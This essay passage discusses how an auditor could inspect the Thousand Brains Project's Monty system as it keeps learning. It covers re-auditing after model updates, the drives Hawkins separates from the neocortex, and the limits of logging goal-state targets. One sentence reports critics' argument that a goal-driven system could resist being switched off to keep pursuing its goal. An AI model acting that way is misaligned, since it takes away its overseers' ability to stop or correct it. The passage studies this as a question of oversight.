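A large language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so an audit of one version remains valid for as long as people use that version. Monty's designers, however, want it to keep learning while it works. In the unlabelled tests, Monty adds points to an existing model whenever it classifies an object as one it has already learned. In the Project's example, a tomato can's model later takes in points from a peach can. If an auditor had read and approved the tomato can's model before that, the audit report would no longer describe the current model, even though the model's ID would be the same.

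Explicit models make growth easier to manage than it would be in most neural networks. The auditor can save a copy of every model and later have software list the points that Monty has added. Because Monty stores each object separately, the second audit can be much shorter than the first.

Stacking weakens that advantage. If the tyre's model absorbs a steering wheel, the meaning of every car model changes, even though the cars' stored points stay the same. Comparing saved files would reveal only the change to the tyre, so the auditor would also have to recheck every model that refers to the tyre, every model that refers to those, and so on up. Changing a part as common as a wheel or a handle could mean repeating a large share of the audit.

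Monty's developers already ask contributors to rerun its tests after every functional change to the code, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Running Benchmarks* page. A system that learns on its own can change its behaviour without a code change, so its owner would need some other trigger, such as a limit on how many models may change before the next audit. The owner could also stop the system learning between audits, but it would then lose one of the main abilities its designers want. The agenda of the Thousand Brains Project's *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025) included the question of when a learning module should stop learning.

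### Drives, goals and the rest of the system

Even from a complete and current reading of the models, an auditor would learn what the system knows, but much less about what it will try to do. This does not alarm Hawkins, who argues in his 2021 book that the neocortex learns a model of the world, while fear, hunger and ambition come from older parts of the brain. In his view, a machine built on the neocortex alone would have no such drives unless somebody added them. He compares the model to a map, which has no goals of its own, though a general can use it to plan an attack and a merchant can use it to plan a trade route.

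Steven Byrnes, who doubts that anyone could read a large brain-like model, agrees with much of this division between the model and the drives. But he objects that a model without drives does nothing useful, so developers will add some, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to choose drives that reliably produce the behaviour developers want. Critics also point out that a system could resist being switched off even without an instinct for survival, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on if it understands that it cannot reach the goal while switched off.

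Monty already shows, in a small and harmless way, how one goal can produce another. Its programmers gave it the aim of telling its two leading hypotheses apart. It can derive from that aim and its stored models that it should inspect the edge of a mug's base, even though nobody programmed that specific movement. Hawkins is right that the aim did not come from the models, but the critics are also right that once a system has an aim, an accurate model lets it find intermediate steps that its designers never listed.

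Leadholm and colleagues describe a *goal state generator* inside each of Monty's learning modules. It sends the motor system a target in the same message format that the modules use for everything else, and the motor system turns the target into commands for a particular camera or arm. An auditor could log these targets to see where the modules were directing the camera or arm. To understand why, the auditor would also need to know which larger goal each target served, but a message made up of a pose and optional features need not include that information.

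If Monty learned from rewards, an auditor would have to examine its preferences as well as its object models. Monty now learns those models without rewards, but Leadholm and colleagues say that it could also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to prefer. They leave that combination to future research. A household robot that used both might have a legible model of a kitchen, with the knife in the right drawer, and a separate set of learned preferences that determined when it took the knife out. The auditor could check the knife's position against the real drawer, but to understand the preferences would have to read the reward rules and what the robot had learned from them, and test what it did.
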